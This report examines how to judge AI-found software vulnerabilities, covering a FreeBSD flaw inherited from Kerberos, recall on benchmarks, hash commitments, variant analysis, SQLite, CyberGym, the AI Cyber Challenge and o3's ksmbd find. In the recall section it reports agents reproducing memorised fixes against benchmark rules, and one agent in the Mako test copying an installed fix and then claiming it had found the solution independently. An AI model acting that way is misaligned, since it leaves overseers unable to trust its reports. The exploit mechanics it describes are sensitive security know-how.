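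When a request arrives, one routine checks its signature. To do this, it rebuilds part of the request in a 128-byte buffer on the stack, the area of memory where running code keeps temporary data. It writes 32 bytes of fixed fields, which leaves room for 96 more, and then copies in the sender's credentials. The credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, and the routine didn't check that they would fit, so they could run up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The album program has the same flaw with different numbers.

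The flaw had been in FreeBSD for 17 years. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's public record of the finding, includes Carlini's message to the FreeBSD developers. He was almost certain of the result but uneasy, because "this feels like something that would have been caught".

Someone had already found the same flaw in other software. In September 2007, Zero Day Initiative's advisory *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* described CVE-2007-3999, a flaw in MIT Kerberos, which people use to prove their identity over a network. The advisory credits Tenable Network Security with the discovery. The flaw was in Kerberos's own routine for checking RPCSEC_GSS signatures, and the advisory prints the faulty line of code. Exactly the same line was in FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c* before the 2026 fix.

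The notices at the top of the two source files prove a common origin. Matching lines alone would not, because two programmers who implement the same protocol might write the same short instruction. FreeBSD's file has a copyright notice from 2000 naming the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song, and it still has the identification line of a file called svc_auth_gss.c, revision 1.27, from January 2002. The Kerberos file, a copy of which is available as FreeBSD's *svc_auth_gss.c*, has the same notice and is marked revision 1.28, from October 2002. In the commit message *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*, the FreeBSD developer who added the code also described it as "based on an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes.

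| | MIT Kerberos, CVE-2007-3999 | FreeBSD kernel, CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | svcauth_gss_validate | svc_rpc_gss_validate |
| Mistake | Copies credentials into a 128-byte stack buffer without checking that they fit | The same |
| Longest credentials that earlier code lets through | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Ancestor | University of Michigan, svc_auth_gss.c, revision 1.28 | University of Michigan, svc_auth_gss.c, revision 1.27 |
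| Advisory | 12 September 2007 | 26 March 2026 |

The two routines therefore share an ancestor, and the mistake was almost certainly in it. In 2007, the Linux distribution Debian had to fix the mistake in both Kerberos and a separate library, librpcsecgss, according to its *CVE-2007-3999*. On 3 November 2008, almost fourteen months after the Kerberos advisory, FreeBSD added its version to the kernel without the check.

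By June 2025, FreeBSD's source code also contained the corrected Kerberos routine, which rejects any credentials that won't fit in the buffer alongside the fixed fields just before it copies them. The kernel routine, in another directory, still had no such check. FreeBSD developer Mark Johnston fixed the kernel routine on 26 March 2026 in a change that removed one line and added nine.

Carlini's message to FreeBSD doesn't mention the Kerberos flaw. The common ancestor shows that Claude could have recognised the FreeBSD flaw from a published description, but not that it did. The flaw is plain enough that Claude could also have found it without knowing about the Kerberos one, by using its general knowledge of buffer overflows or by comparing the size of the buffer with the longest credentials. Epoch AI notes that the startup AISLE claims even some small open models can recognise several of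 the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased.

In this case, the claim that a zero-day discovery "must be genuine" is partly right. FreeBSD's developers didn't know about the flaw, and Claude's discovery led them to fix it. For more than 17 years, reviewers had missed its connection to a public 2007 Kerberos advisory. But that advisory had already described the mistake down to the faulty line, so the discovery can't show that Claude found a kind of mistake nobody had described.

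### Recall on benchmarks of old flaws

Memory is a bigger problem for benchmarks that use old flaws. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) examined this for a benchmark run by the security company Endor Labs. Agents work on code from real projects whose developers once fixed a security flaw, and separate tests check whether the agents' code works and whether it is secure. The instructions forbid agents to search the web or the project's history for the original fix. The benchmark measures how well agents write secure code, so its figures don't apply directly to finding flaws, but a model could recall an old vulnerability in the same way.

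Compagna's team confirmed 182 cases of cheating, and in 137 of them the model had reproduced a fix from its training data. Some of the agents' code contained long comments that matched the original fix word for word. Other code included the flaw's CVE number, which nobody had given to the agent.

After the corrections, Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, fell from 23.5% to 14.5% on security and from 80.7% to 73.7% on working code. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, gained 4.5 points on security. Part of the change came from better scoring of the tests, but Compagna attributes most of the movement across the leaderboard to cheating that the team had previously missed.

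The true amount of recall could be higher, because copied comments only expose fixes that a model reproduces word for word, not those it recalls and rewrites in its own way. Recall can also go unnoticed in zero-day reports. A model that learned from the Kerberos advisory that this routine lacks a length check might report the flaw in FreeBSD without repeating any sentence from the advisory.

A model's own account of its work is also unreliable evidence. In one test involving Mako, a Python library, the agent found an installed copy that already contained the fix. It copied the code exactly, then wrote that the installed copy confirmed a solution it had worked out independently, though the record of its work contained no earlier attempt. FreeBSD's source code also contained a corrected version of the faulty routine. A full record of Claude's run would show whether the agent had opened that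 file before it reported the flaw.

Compagna suggests renaming parts of the code and rearranging it so that models can't recognise a project, the same method used to disguise Blocks World problems. For the FreeBSD flaw, an investigator could remove the Michigan notice, rename the routine and its variables, and test whether the model still detects the missing check. It probably would, since the mistake is so simple.

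### Training cutoffs and hash commitments

A training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. If a flaw became public after the cutoff, the model can't have learned the published account in training. OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning in its test of Astra on recent V8 flaws.

The relevant date is when information about the flaw first became public, which may be earlier than the advisory. Suppose the album program's developers add a length check to their public code in May, a model's training data ends in June, and the developers publish an advisory in July. A benchmark that sorts flaws by advisory date would count this one as new to the model, although the fix may be in its training data. The training cutoff can also mislead if a company keeps training the model on newer material after the main stage. Nor can the cutoff rule out that the training data described a similar,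 older flaw. Any model trained on a broad collection of web pages could have been trained on the 2007 Kerberos advisory, no matter how early in 2026 its training ended.

Companies also need to prove that they found a flaw by a certain date without publishing details that attackers could use. A company can write a document describing the flaw and immediately publish its hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. After the developers have fixed the flaw, the company can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document or, in practice, produce a different document with the same hash, so a match shows that the company had that exact document when it published the hash.

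Carlini and colleagues published hashes for many of their unpatched findings. They point out that a hash proves nothing about a document's contents, and that the file could even be empty. Once Anthropic publishes a document, others can check whether the flaw is real. But the hash can't show whether an AI system or a person found the flaw, how many attempts it took, or whether somebody else already knew. A company could also publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the documents that turned out to be correct, so readers should check how many documents remain unpublished.

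The record for the FreeBSD flaw shows why the dates also need checking. Anthropic dates the hash 20 March 2026, but the hashed document contains a creation time of 14 May, seven weeks after FreeBSD's advisory. Changing even one character of a document changes its hash, so Anthropic can't have computed this hash in March. The explanation may be harmless, since the same record lists 14 May as the date the finding went into a tracker. But the hash doesn't prove that Anthropic knew about the flaw before FreeBSD published it. FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March, which credited Carlini and Claude, is better evidence.

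## Checking whether a known bug led to the new one

An unreported flaw can still resemble a published one, as the FreeBSD flaw resembled one in Kerberos. Some finders start from a fixed bug and search for the same mistake elsewhere, which security researchers call variant analysis. If an AI system found its flaw this way, the people who worked out the earlier bug deserve part of the credit. Their share depends on how similar the two flaws are and on who made the connection.

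### From an old fix to a new flaw

Suppose the developers of the photo album program add a missing length check to the code for original-format captions and publish the change. An analyst who reads the change can infer the mistake, which was copying as many bytes as the file specified. The analyst then lists the other places where the program copies text whose length comes from a file. The list includes the code for new-format captions, which has no length check.

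The fix can also be faulty. Suppose the new check rejects any length above 64 but treats the length as a number that may be negative. A length of −1 would pass. If the copying instruction then read the same 32 bits as a positive number, it would try to copy more than four billion bytes. Stone (2022), who studied zero-day attacks for Google's Project Zero, describes a similar failure on the iPhone. A fix for a buffer overflow in the code that manages the screen set a maximum size but no minimum, and attackers exploited the missing minimum.

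A year earlier, *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) had separated these two kinds of failure. A correct patch closes the flaw completely, and a comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere the mistake occurs. The faulty album fix is not correct in this sense. A sound fix to the original format alone would be correct but not comprehensive, because the new format would still have the flaw.

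Variant analysis differs from exploiting a known vulnerability, although both can begin with the same patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers compare software before and after an update to locate the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. An attacker who finds a variant can also attack people who have installed it.

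Running an input on the versions from before and after a patch shows whether an AI system has reproduced the known bug or found a different one. When Xiao and colleagues asked models to reproduce patched Firefox flaws, they counted a success only if the input crashed the old version and not the new one. If both versions crash, either the patch was incomplete or the input triggered a different bug.

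### How often human attackers use variants

Project Zero checked how many of the zero-days that attackers had used against real people were closely related to bugs that were already public.

| Period | Zero-days that attackers used | Variants of earlier bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | At least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives the figures for all of 2022 and reports that eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days attackers had used in the previous two years.

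Some of the resemblances are very close. In 2019, attackers exploited a Windows printing component that let a message from a less trusted program control a copy in memory. In 2020, they exploited the same component in nearly the same way by sending a message with a different type number. Between late 2018 and early 2020, one group used four flaws in JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer. Each time, the engine lost track of a variable that a script was still using. The group exploited all four by the same method, which Stone compares to "plug and play".

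Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, looked more broadly at how many of the attacks were new in any respect, and concluded that only two of 58 zero-days stood out as novel. Both belonged to one attack on iPhones. The first was a classic integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too big for the space reserved for it, but the exploit built on it was novel. The second escaped the phone's protective sandbox using only logic errors.

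These counts cover only detected attacks. Novel attacks may be harder to detect, so their real share could be higher. Google also defines variants fairly broadly, including flaws that developers fixed and later reopened by accident, such as one in the browser engine WebKit that was fixed in 2013 and reopened in 2016. Google offers several explanations for the rise from 25% to 41%, including better recognition of variants by defenders and less thorough patching by developers, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

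Even so, the counts give a human baseline for judging AI systems, because they predate AI agents that find zero-days. Well-funded attackers relied on variants for a quarter to two fifths of the zero-days that defenders caught them using, and almost never needed anything new. More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and attributed them to "known, yet prolific, problems". The Windows printing case doesn't show that its attackers could only copy. Likewise, an AI system that finds a variant has shown one method that works for it, and may have others.

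### Big Sleep and the rowid in SQLite

Google's team chose variant analysis for the first large real-world test of its agent Big Sleep partly because Google Project Zero reasoned that attackers kept finding variants by hand with little effort and that fuzzing was not catching them. The team also thought the task suited language models better than an open-ended hunt for bugs, because it begins with a concrete theory: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

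The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It gave the agent each remaining change with the developers' note on it, and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model.

The change that started this run, its seed, concerned virtual tables. A program can query a virtual table like an ordinary one, but code produces its rows on demand. Before running a query, SQLite sends that code a list of the query's conditions so the code can plan a fast way to answer. The agent concluded from the seed that SQLite had probably been numbering some of these conditions wrongly, which could slow queries or make them return wrong results. It guessed that the functions that prepare the list might contain a vulnerability.

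The agent tried to check this by adapting a test that came with the seed. The test failed because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the code for built-in virtual tables and chose generate_series, which produces a sequence of numbers such as 1 to 10. A query on that table crashed the program.

The crash happened in the code for generate_series, outside the functions the agent had suspected. SQLite identifies the column in each condition by number, and uses −1 for the rowid, the internal number of a row. The code for generate_series subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a list of seven slots.

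| Condition on | Column number | After subtracting 1 | Where the program writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the sequence | 1 | 0 | First slot |
| Stop | 2 | 1 | Second slot |
| Step | 3 | 2 | Third slot |
| Rowid | −1 | −2 | Two slots before the list begins |

The programmer had not allowed for the rowid, so a condition on it made the program overwrite memory in front of the list. In the team's tests, this damaged an address that the program used moments later, so the flaw was probably exploitable. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

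This flaw is not a variant by the strict definition. The seed dealt with how SQLite numbers conditions that several parts of a query share, while the new bug came from a special value that one table's code did not handle. The team calls the two only loosely related and says this is common when people do variant analysis, because understanding one bug often leads a researcher to others. The agent could learn from the seed roughly where to look, but not what the mistake was.

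The model's existing knowledge of SQLite also helped. In many runs, it used generate_series without first looking up which virtual tables existed. The flaw was in that table's own code, so a test with a different table would have missed it. The researchers said they would have found it hard to work out how to trigger the bug, and that the agent seemed to know SQLite much better than they did. The model was recalling general knowledge about SQLite rather than the flaw itself, which nobody had published.

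The agent's reasoning is harder to see before the crash than after it. While searching, the agent said only that it wanted to trigger "incorrect constraint handling". After the crash, it explained precisely that a condition on the rowid would produce −2, while the code allowed only 0 to 2. But by then it had an error message that named the function and the broken rule, because the team had built SQLite with assertions, which are checks that stop a program when something that should always be true is false. The agent had only to explain how a query could break that rule. It also swapped the numbers for stop and step, which did no harm here. This run is therefore better evidence that the model could diagnose a crash than that it could predict one.

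The standard fuzzing tools had hardly tested the faulty code, which was recent, so the find was less impressive than SQLite's years of fuzzing make it sound. OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested SQLite without generate_series, the function with the bug. Another common setup included an older version of the function that did not have the bug. A third covered the right program, but few people seem to have used it.

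The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, using sample queries that contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid". AFL ran for 150 CPU-hours without finding it. Fuzzers like AFL keep inputs that make a program run new code, but a query with an ordinary condition on the start of the sequence already runs the faulty line. The line is harmful only when the number is −1, so AFL would not favor queries that came close to triggering the bug. The bug was easy to find only when the samples already included a query very similar to the crashing one.

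AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most of its random changes produce text that SQLite rejects. So the team judged that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The 150 hours show that a determined person with standard tools could have missed this bug, but not that finding it required a language model.

Failing to handle a special value in one piece of code is a familiar mistake, and human attackers exploit it too. Charrier and colleagues describe a Chrome flaw that attackers used in 2025 to escape the browser's sandbox. The flaw arose because Chrome did not properly check special operating-system values, in this case −2.

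### Three showcased bugs from Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, fifteen months after Google published the SQLite bug, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put the model in a virtual machine with the latest versions of the projects, ordinary programming utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no custom scaffold or special instructions for using the tools. As in Anthropic's later work, they concentrated on memory errors, and people checked the results before reporting them.

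The report describes three of the bugs. The search for each began differently, which makes them useful to compare with the bug Big Sleep found after its developers gave it the seed.

GhostScript processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude first tried fuzzing it and reading its code, but neither produced anything significant. It then read the project's history of changes and found one related to security. It worked out what the change had corrected, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one that the developers had left unprotected. A file that crashed GhostScript confirmed the flaw. This is variant analysis in the strict sense, because the known bug led directly to the new one, but Claude chose both the method and the starting bug itself.

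OpenSC is a set of tools for smart cards. Fuzzing and reading the code failed here too, so Claude searched for calls to functions that often cause vulnerabilities. It found several consecutive calls to strcat, a C function that appends one piece of text to another without checking that the result fits. The combined text could overflow its buffer. Existing fuzzers had seldom reached this code because many conditions had to hold first. Claude applied a rule that C programmers have known for decades, rather than knowledge of a particular earlier bug. It might have found the album program's missing length check in much the same way.

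The flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, was that its programmers assumed a compressed picture would always be smaller than the original, and sized the memory buffer accordingly. GIF uses a compression method called LZW, which builds a table of sequences it has already seen and replaces each repeat with a short code. This saves no space when little repeats. In a 256-colour GIF, for example, each pixel takes 8 bits but each code takes at least 9, so a code has to stand for more than one pixel to save space. The table also has a fixed size, and when it fills up, LZW inserts an extra code to clear it. By filling the table, Claude could make the compressed data larger than the original and overflow the buffer.

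| Program | What failed first | What led to the flaw | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostScript | Fuzzing and reading the code | An earlier security fix in the project's history | Variant |
| OpenSC | Fuzzing and reading the code | A function known to be dangerous | New instance of a known pattern |
| CGIF | Nothing reported | A false assumption about how LZW behaves | New instance that took knowledge of the algorithm to demonstrate |

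Some critics responded that this was all pattern matching. They said the model had tried and failed to analyse the code, and succeeded only by falling back on old fixes and well-known pitfalls. The objection is fair for GhostScript and OpenSC. Anthropic itself says that Claude looks at past fixes and spots patterns that tend to cause problems, in addition to understanding the logic of the code.

CGIF fits the objection less well, because Anthropic mentions neither an earlier fix nor a notorious function. But Claude did not need a new idea, since LZW is old and thoroughly documented, as is the fact that compression can make data larger. The researchers were less surprised by how Claude spotted the flaw than by how it proved the flaw existed. To do that, Claude had to devise an image that would fill the table at the right moment. They note that tests could run every line and every branch of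 CGIF and still miss the bug. Matching the code to a known pattern would not have produced that image, because Claude had to work out how the algorithm would behave on particular data.

Willison reproduces a comment in which Ptacek tells sceptics that language models should be good at vulnerability research because the whole field is "pattern-driven" and has a huge public stock of patterns to learn from. If Ptacek is right, the pattern matching that critics object to is an ordinary part of vulnerability research, and Project Zero's counts support that view. The objection still matters for the ceiling claim, which predicts that AI will find variants of known bugs. It has little bearing on the sufficiency claim, because a flaw found by pattern matching can be as dangerous as any other.

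The three cases also can't show what share of the 500 came from patterns, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate the advantages that language models have over other tools. A better test would repeat the searches with the clues removed. For GhostScript, an investigator could delete the commit history and see whether Claude still found the flaw. For OpenSC, the investigator could replace strcat with an equivalent function that has an unfamiliar name. A large drop in success would show that Claude had relied heavily on the clues.

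Outsiders also questioned whether the bugs were serious. A reader commenting under Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had described only three of hundreds of flaws, and said it was unclear how anyone could exploit the one in OpenSC. Malcolm looked for the fixes on 20 February in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (2026). All three projects had changed their code, but none of the flaws appeared to have a CVE number, and only CGIF had released its fix. Malcolm did not know whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how important the flaws were.

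The code changes show that the bugs were real, but Anthropic and its reviewers assigned the "high-severity" label. The same model's next project gives better evidence of severity, because the software's owner did the rating. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

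### Measuring what a known bug is worth

Individual discoveries rarely show whether the AI would have found the bug without the clue. A benchmark can test this by giving an agent the same task with and without a clue. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 old vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz originally found in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the program as it was before the fix but doesn't crash the fixed version.

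The agent can receive four levels of information. The first is only the old code, typically almost 400,000 lines. The second adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. The third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the fourth adds the developers' fix.

An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when given only the code, and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) when also given a description of a couple of dozen words. One description, for instance, identified the faulty function in an image program and the trigger, a certain part of the file being too short. The agent searched for the function's name, found a sample image among the project's test files and altered a copy until the program crashed. The third and fourth levels raised the agent's success rate much further.

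The agent found bugs more often than the 3.5% suggests, because an input that triggered some other flaw would usually crash both versions and count as a failure. The figure also dates from 2025, and newer models are far stronger. The comparison between levels is more useful than either number.

GPT-4.1 might have remembered some of these flaws from its training. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared results on flaws that became public before and after each model's training cutoff. When given descriptions, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only eight successes in the later group, too few to rule out a moderate effect of memory. When given only the code, the agent reproduced five of the 142 later flaws (again 3.5%), so it sometimes found a bug without a description or a published report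 to remember.

The benchmark also led to new discoveries by accident. In 759 cases across 60 projects, agents trying to reproduce one flaw produced an input that also crashed the fixed version. Thirty-five of these inputs still crashed the latest version of the software. The researchers analysed them by hand and identified nine separate zero-days, which had existed for an average of at least 969 days.

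Other crashes showed that the developers' original fixes were incomplete. The researchers compared the crash reports from before and after each fix, examined the similar ones, and found 18 patches that had left the same underlying flaw open. These are the study's clearest examples of a known bug leading to another way to trigger the same flaw, since the agent had a description of the bug and found a route that the fix did not block. Only one of the 18 still affected the latest version, so developers had since closed the rest.

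The paper's 34 zero-days should be divided in the same way. Nine were by-products of work on known bugs. (The introduction gives slightly different figures, ten zero-days and 17 incomplete patches.) The other 25 came from a separate experiment in which agents received the current code of 431 projects and no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found seven and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. Most of the zero-days therefore came from agents that had not been given an earlier bug to work from. The agents may still have relied on general patterns, since the benchmark covers only errors that a sanitizer can detect, and most of those belong to long-established classes.

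GPT-5 was also better at reproducing known flaws, with a success rate of 22% on a sample of 300 when it reasoned at length. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that skill at reproducing old bugs predicts skill at finding new ones. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for that, because GPT-5 was the stronger model at most things. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping group, covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects and tests whether agents can discover a flaw, demonstrate it and write the fix. Researchers could score many models on each stage to check whether the two skills rise together.

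## Measuring how much of the discovery was search

An agent with no hint about where a bug is can still find one by looking in enough places. When the CyberGym agents had no known bug to work from, they found zero-days in fewer than one in ten of the projects they examined. Such a success is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed and what they cost.

### The price of one find

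Suppose each run of an agent has a probability p of finding a particular bug, and the runs don't affect one another. The chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A find takes 1/p runs on average, so if each run costs c, a find costs about c/p. The table is based on an assumed cost of $20 a run.

| Chance per run | Runs for a 50% chance of a find | Runs for a 95% chance | Average cost of one find |
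|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | $200 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | $20,000 |

To search for zero-days with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues first had Claude rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet would get a 5. Their scaffold then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. Another agent judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting, which removed bugs that were technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

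A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. One of them found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. That run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

One success in a thousand runs suggests that p, the chance that a single run finds the flaw, is about 0.001. At that rate, a thousand runs would find it at least once about 63% of the time, so Anthropic could have spent the same money and missed it. The estimate is very rough, because one success in a thousand is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At about $20 a run, the average cost of finding this flaw could be anywhere from $3,600 to $800,000. But the same runs also produced several dozen other findings. If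 there were about 40, each cost around $500.

The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but these runs didn't, because each agent concentrated on a different file. Suppose only the agent with the right file could have found the flaw, and it had a 50% chance. The whole sweep of a thousand runs would then succeed half the time. A successful sweep would show only one success in a thousand runs, even though the model had a 50% chance with the right file. The total number of runs therefore depends on both how many places the system had to search and how often it finds the bug when it looks in the right one.

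### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested automated searches for vulnerabilities under common rules. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the competition's records. Taesoo Kim, the paper's last author, was on the winning team.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system ran for about 143 hours without human help, with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored tasks used 24 real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. They wrote most of these by hand and modelled them on past flaws. A model couldn't have memorised the planted flaws, but it might well have learned about similar ones.

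For roughly half of the vulnerabilities, the systems had to search a whole project, and for the rest they had to examine one recent change. The organisers supplied small programs that fed inputs to each project, so the systems didn't have to work out how to run it.

| Submission | Most points available |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a vulnerability | 2 |
| A patch | 6 |
| A verdict on a warning from a static analysis tool | 1 |
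| A bundle linking submissions about the same vulnerability | 7, with an equal penalty if any link was wrong |

Inputs, patches and verdicts lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organisers also multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r was the share of accurate submissions. This multiplier took almost nothing from a team that was right 90% of the time and only about 6% from one that was right half the time, so teams could guess often with little penalty.

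All seven teams ran many fuzzers in parallel. Six also used language models to create starting inputs, usually by having the model write a short Python script that generated them. Five had models look for likely bugs in the code and then try to build an input that triggered each one.

Most teams used language models and fuzzers together. In the photo album program, a language model could read the code, learn the four-byte tag and write a valid new-format file with a short caption. That file would not crash the program, but a fuzzer that started from it could lengthen the caption until the program crashed. Fuzzers in turn showed the models which code no input had reached yet. The teams differed in how much they left to the models. Trail of Bits used mid-priced models, and only where traditional tools fell short. Theori relied mostly on its agents, and Team Atlanta combined as many independent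 methods as it could.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the planted flaws to see how many it could find without a language model. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The comparison favours the fuzzers, because the researchers pointed them only at entry points that led to a planted flaw and gave them three attempts of up to six hours. The organisers had also meant some flaws to be easy to find, since they wanted to test patching.

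The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzing missed. Some required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file with a form. Others lay behind a check that random changes seldom pass, such as a text pattern or a layer of compression. The researchers credit the language models with most of this advantage, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. However, 15 of the 22 came from tasks that specified which recent change to examine. Both the fuzzing and the finalists missed seven other flaws, two of which involved encryption or similar calculations that the models kept getting wrong.

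The final scores reflect these abilities less than one might expect. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, mostly because its system kept working. The other two were competitive early on, but their systems stopped partway through the final. Theori also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, which dropped it from second place to third. Zhang and colleagues concluded that stability and accuracy decided the results, and that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have ranked in the top three.

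The official percentages differ because DARPA revised its count of planted vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) first gave the count as 70, then corrected it to 63 after a further review.

| | Out of 70 | Out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Found: 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched: 43 | 61% | 68% |

The teams patched 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities and 80% of those they found. DARPA incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that teams identified.

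Patching also shows how much a search depends on the check applied to its results. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Code fix the planted flaws. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Sanitizers are seldom wrong in this way about crashes.

When the contest ended, DARPA counted 18 real flaws besides the planted ones, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them with patches. DARPA then offered prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important open-source software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

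DARPA's average cost of about $152 was per "competition task", not per vulnerability. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, which was 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its model budget. Even if it had found all 54 vulnerabilities by itself, each would have cost about $1,900, though the money also paid for patches and other work.

### The o3 bug in the Linux kernel

The contest's systems could test their guesses by running the program. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes a search without such tests. He gave OpenAI's o3 model instructions and source code from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no tools or agent scaffold.

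Heelan had already found a use-after-free vulnerability in ksmbd's login code by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. If a user logged in again during a session, the server could free the memory that held the user's details and then keep using it. Heelan told the model to look for use-after-free errors, described what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and urged it not to report anything doubtful. He ran the same request 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code.

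| Result for the login bug, 3,300 lines | Count |
|---|---|
| Found the bug | 8 |
| Reported no bug | 66 |
| Reported something false | 28 |

(The counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. o3 found the login bug in only one of 100 runs. But Heelan noticed that its other reports included a similar bug he hadn't known about, in the code for logging off. The file-sharing protocol lets two connections share one session. If one connection logs off while the server is still handling a request from the other, the server frees the user's details and the unfinished request keeps using them.

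At 8% per run, an investigator needs 9 runs for an even chance of finding the login bug. At 1%, it takes 69. Those runs are cheap compared with the work of reading the results. Heelan estimated one real report for about every 50 false ones, and nothing except a person could sort them. The formula for the cost of a find should therefore include checking:

(c + v) / p

Here v is the average cost of checking whatever one run produces. Suppose a run costs $1, three runs in ten produce a report, and an expert charges $50 to check each report. Then v is $15, and at a 1% success rate one find costs $1,600 instead of $100. (These prices are invented.)

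The find is weaker evidence of novel reasoning because the new bug closely resembles the login bug, with both involving freeing the same record too early, and because Heelan had named the bug class in his instructions. But o3 had to work out that two connections could share a session and that the server waited for only one of them to finish. Heelan believed this was the first public example of a language model finding that kind of bug. Heelan also learned from the report that his own fix for the login bug was not enough. He had suggested clearing the reference to the user's details immediately after freeing them, but the logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable. When he reread o3's earlier reports on the login bug, he found that some had made the same mistake and others had avoided it.

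### Reading every file with a weaker model

If a model usually recognises a bug once it reaches the right file, a cheap model that reads every file might do better than a strong one that chooses which files to read. Eddie Zhang tested this on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. He used a flaw with no public report, advisory or patch, so the models couldn't have learned about it in training. PentesterLab (2026) summarises the results.

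| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Semgrep, a static analysis tool | Missed the flaw |
| Strix, an autonomous agent | Missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens |
| Leading commercial models | Found it on some runs and not others |
| A model on Zhang's own computer, taken through the code file by file | Found it every time, using 120 million tokens |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token. Almost every model spotted the flaw when it reviewed the right file. The local model's advantage was that Zhang could afford to have it read every file.

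Zhang knew about the flaw beforehand, so this shows only that the method can find it. A later run on another program, myVesta, found an unknown vulnerability within eight hours. The phpIPAM flaw was also minor. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12194* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates it 2.3 out of 10. An attacker needs access to an interface that phpIPAM disables by default.

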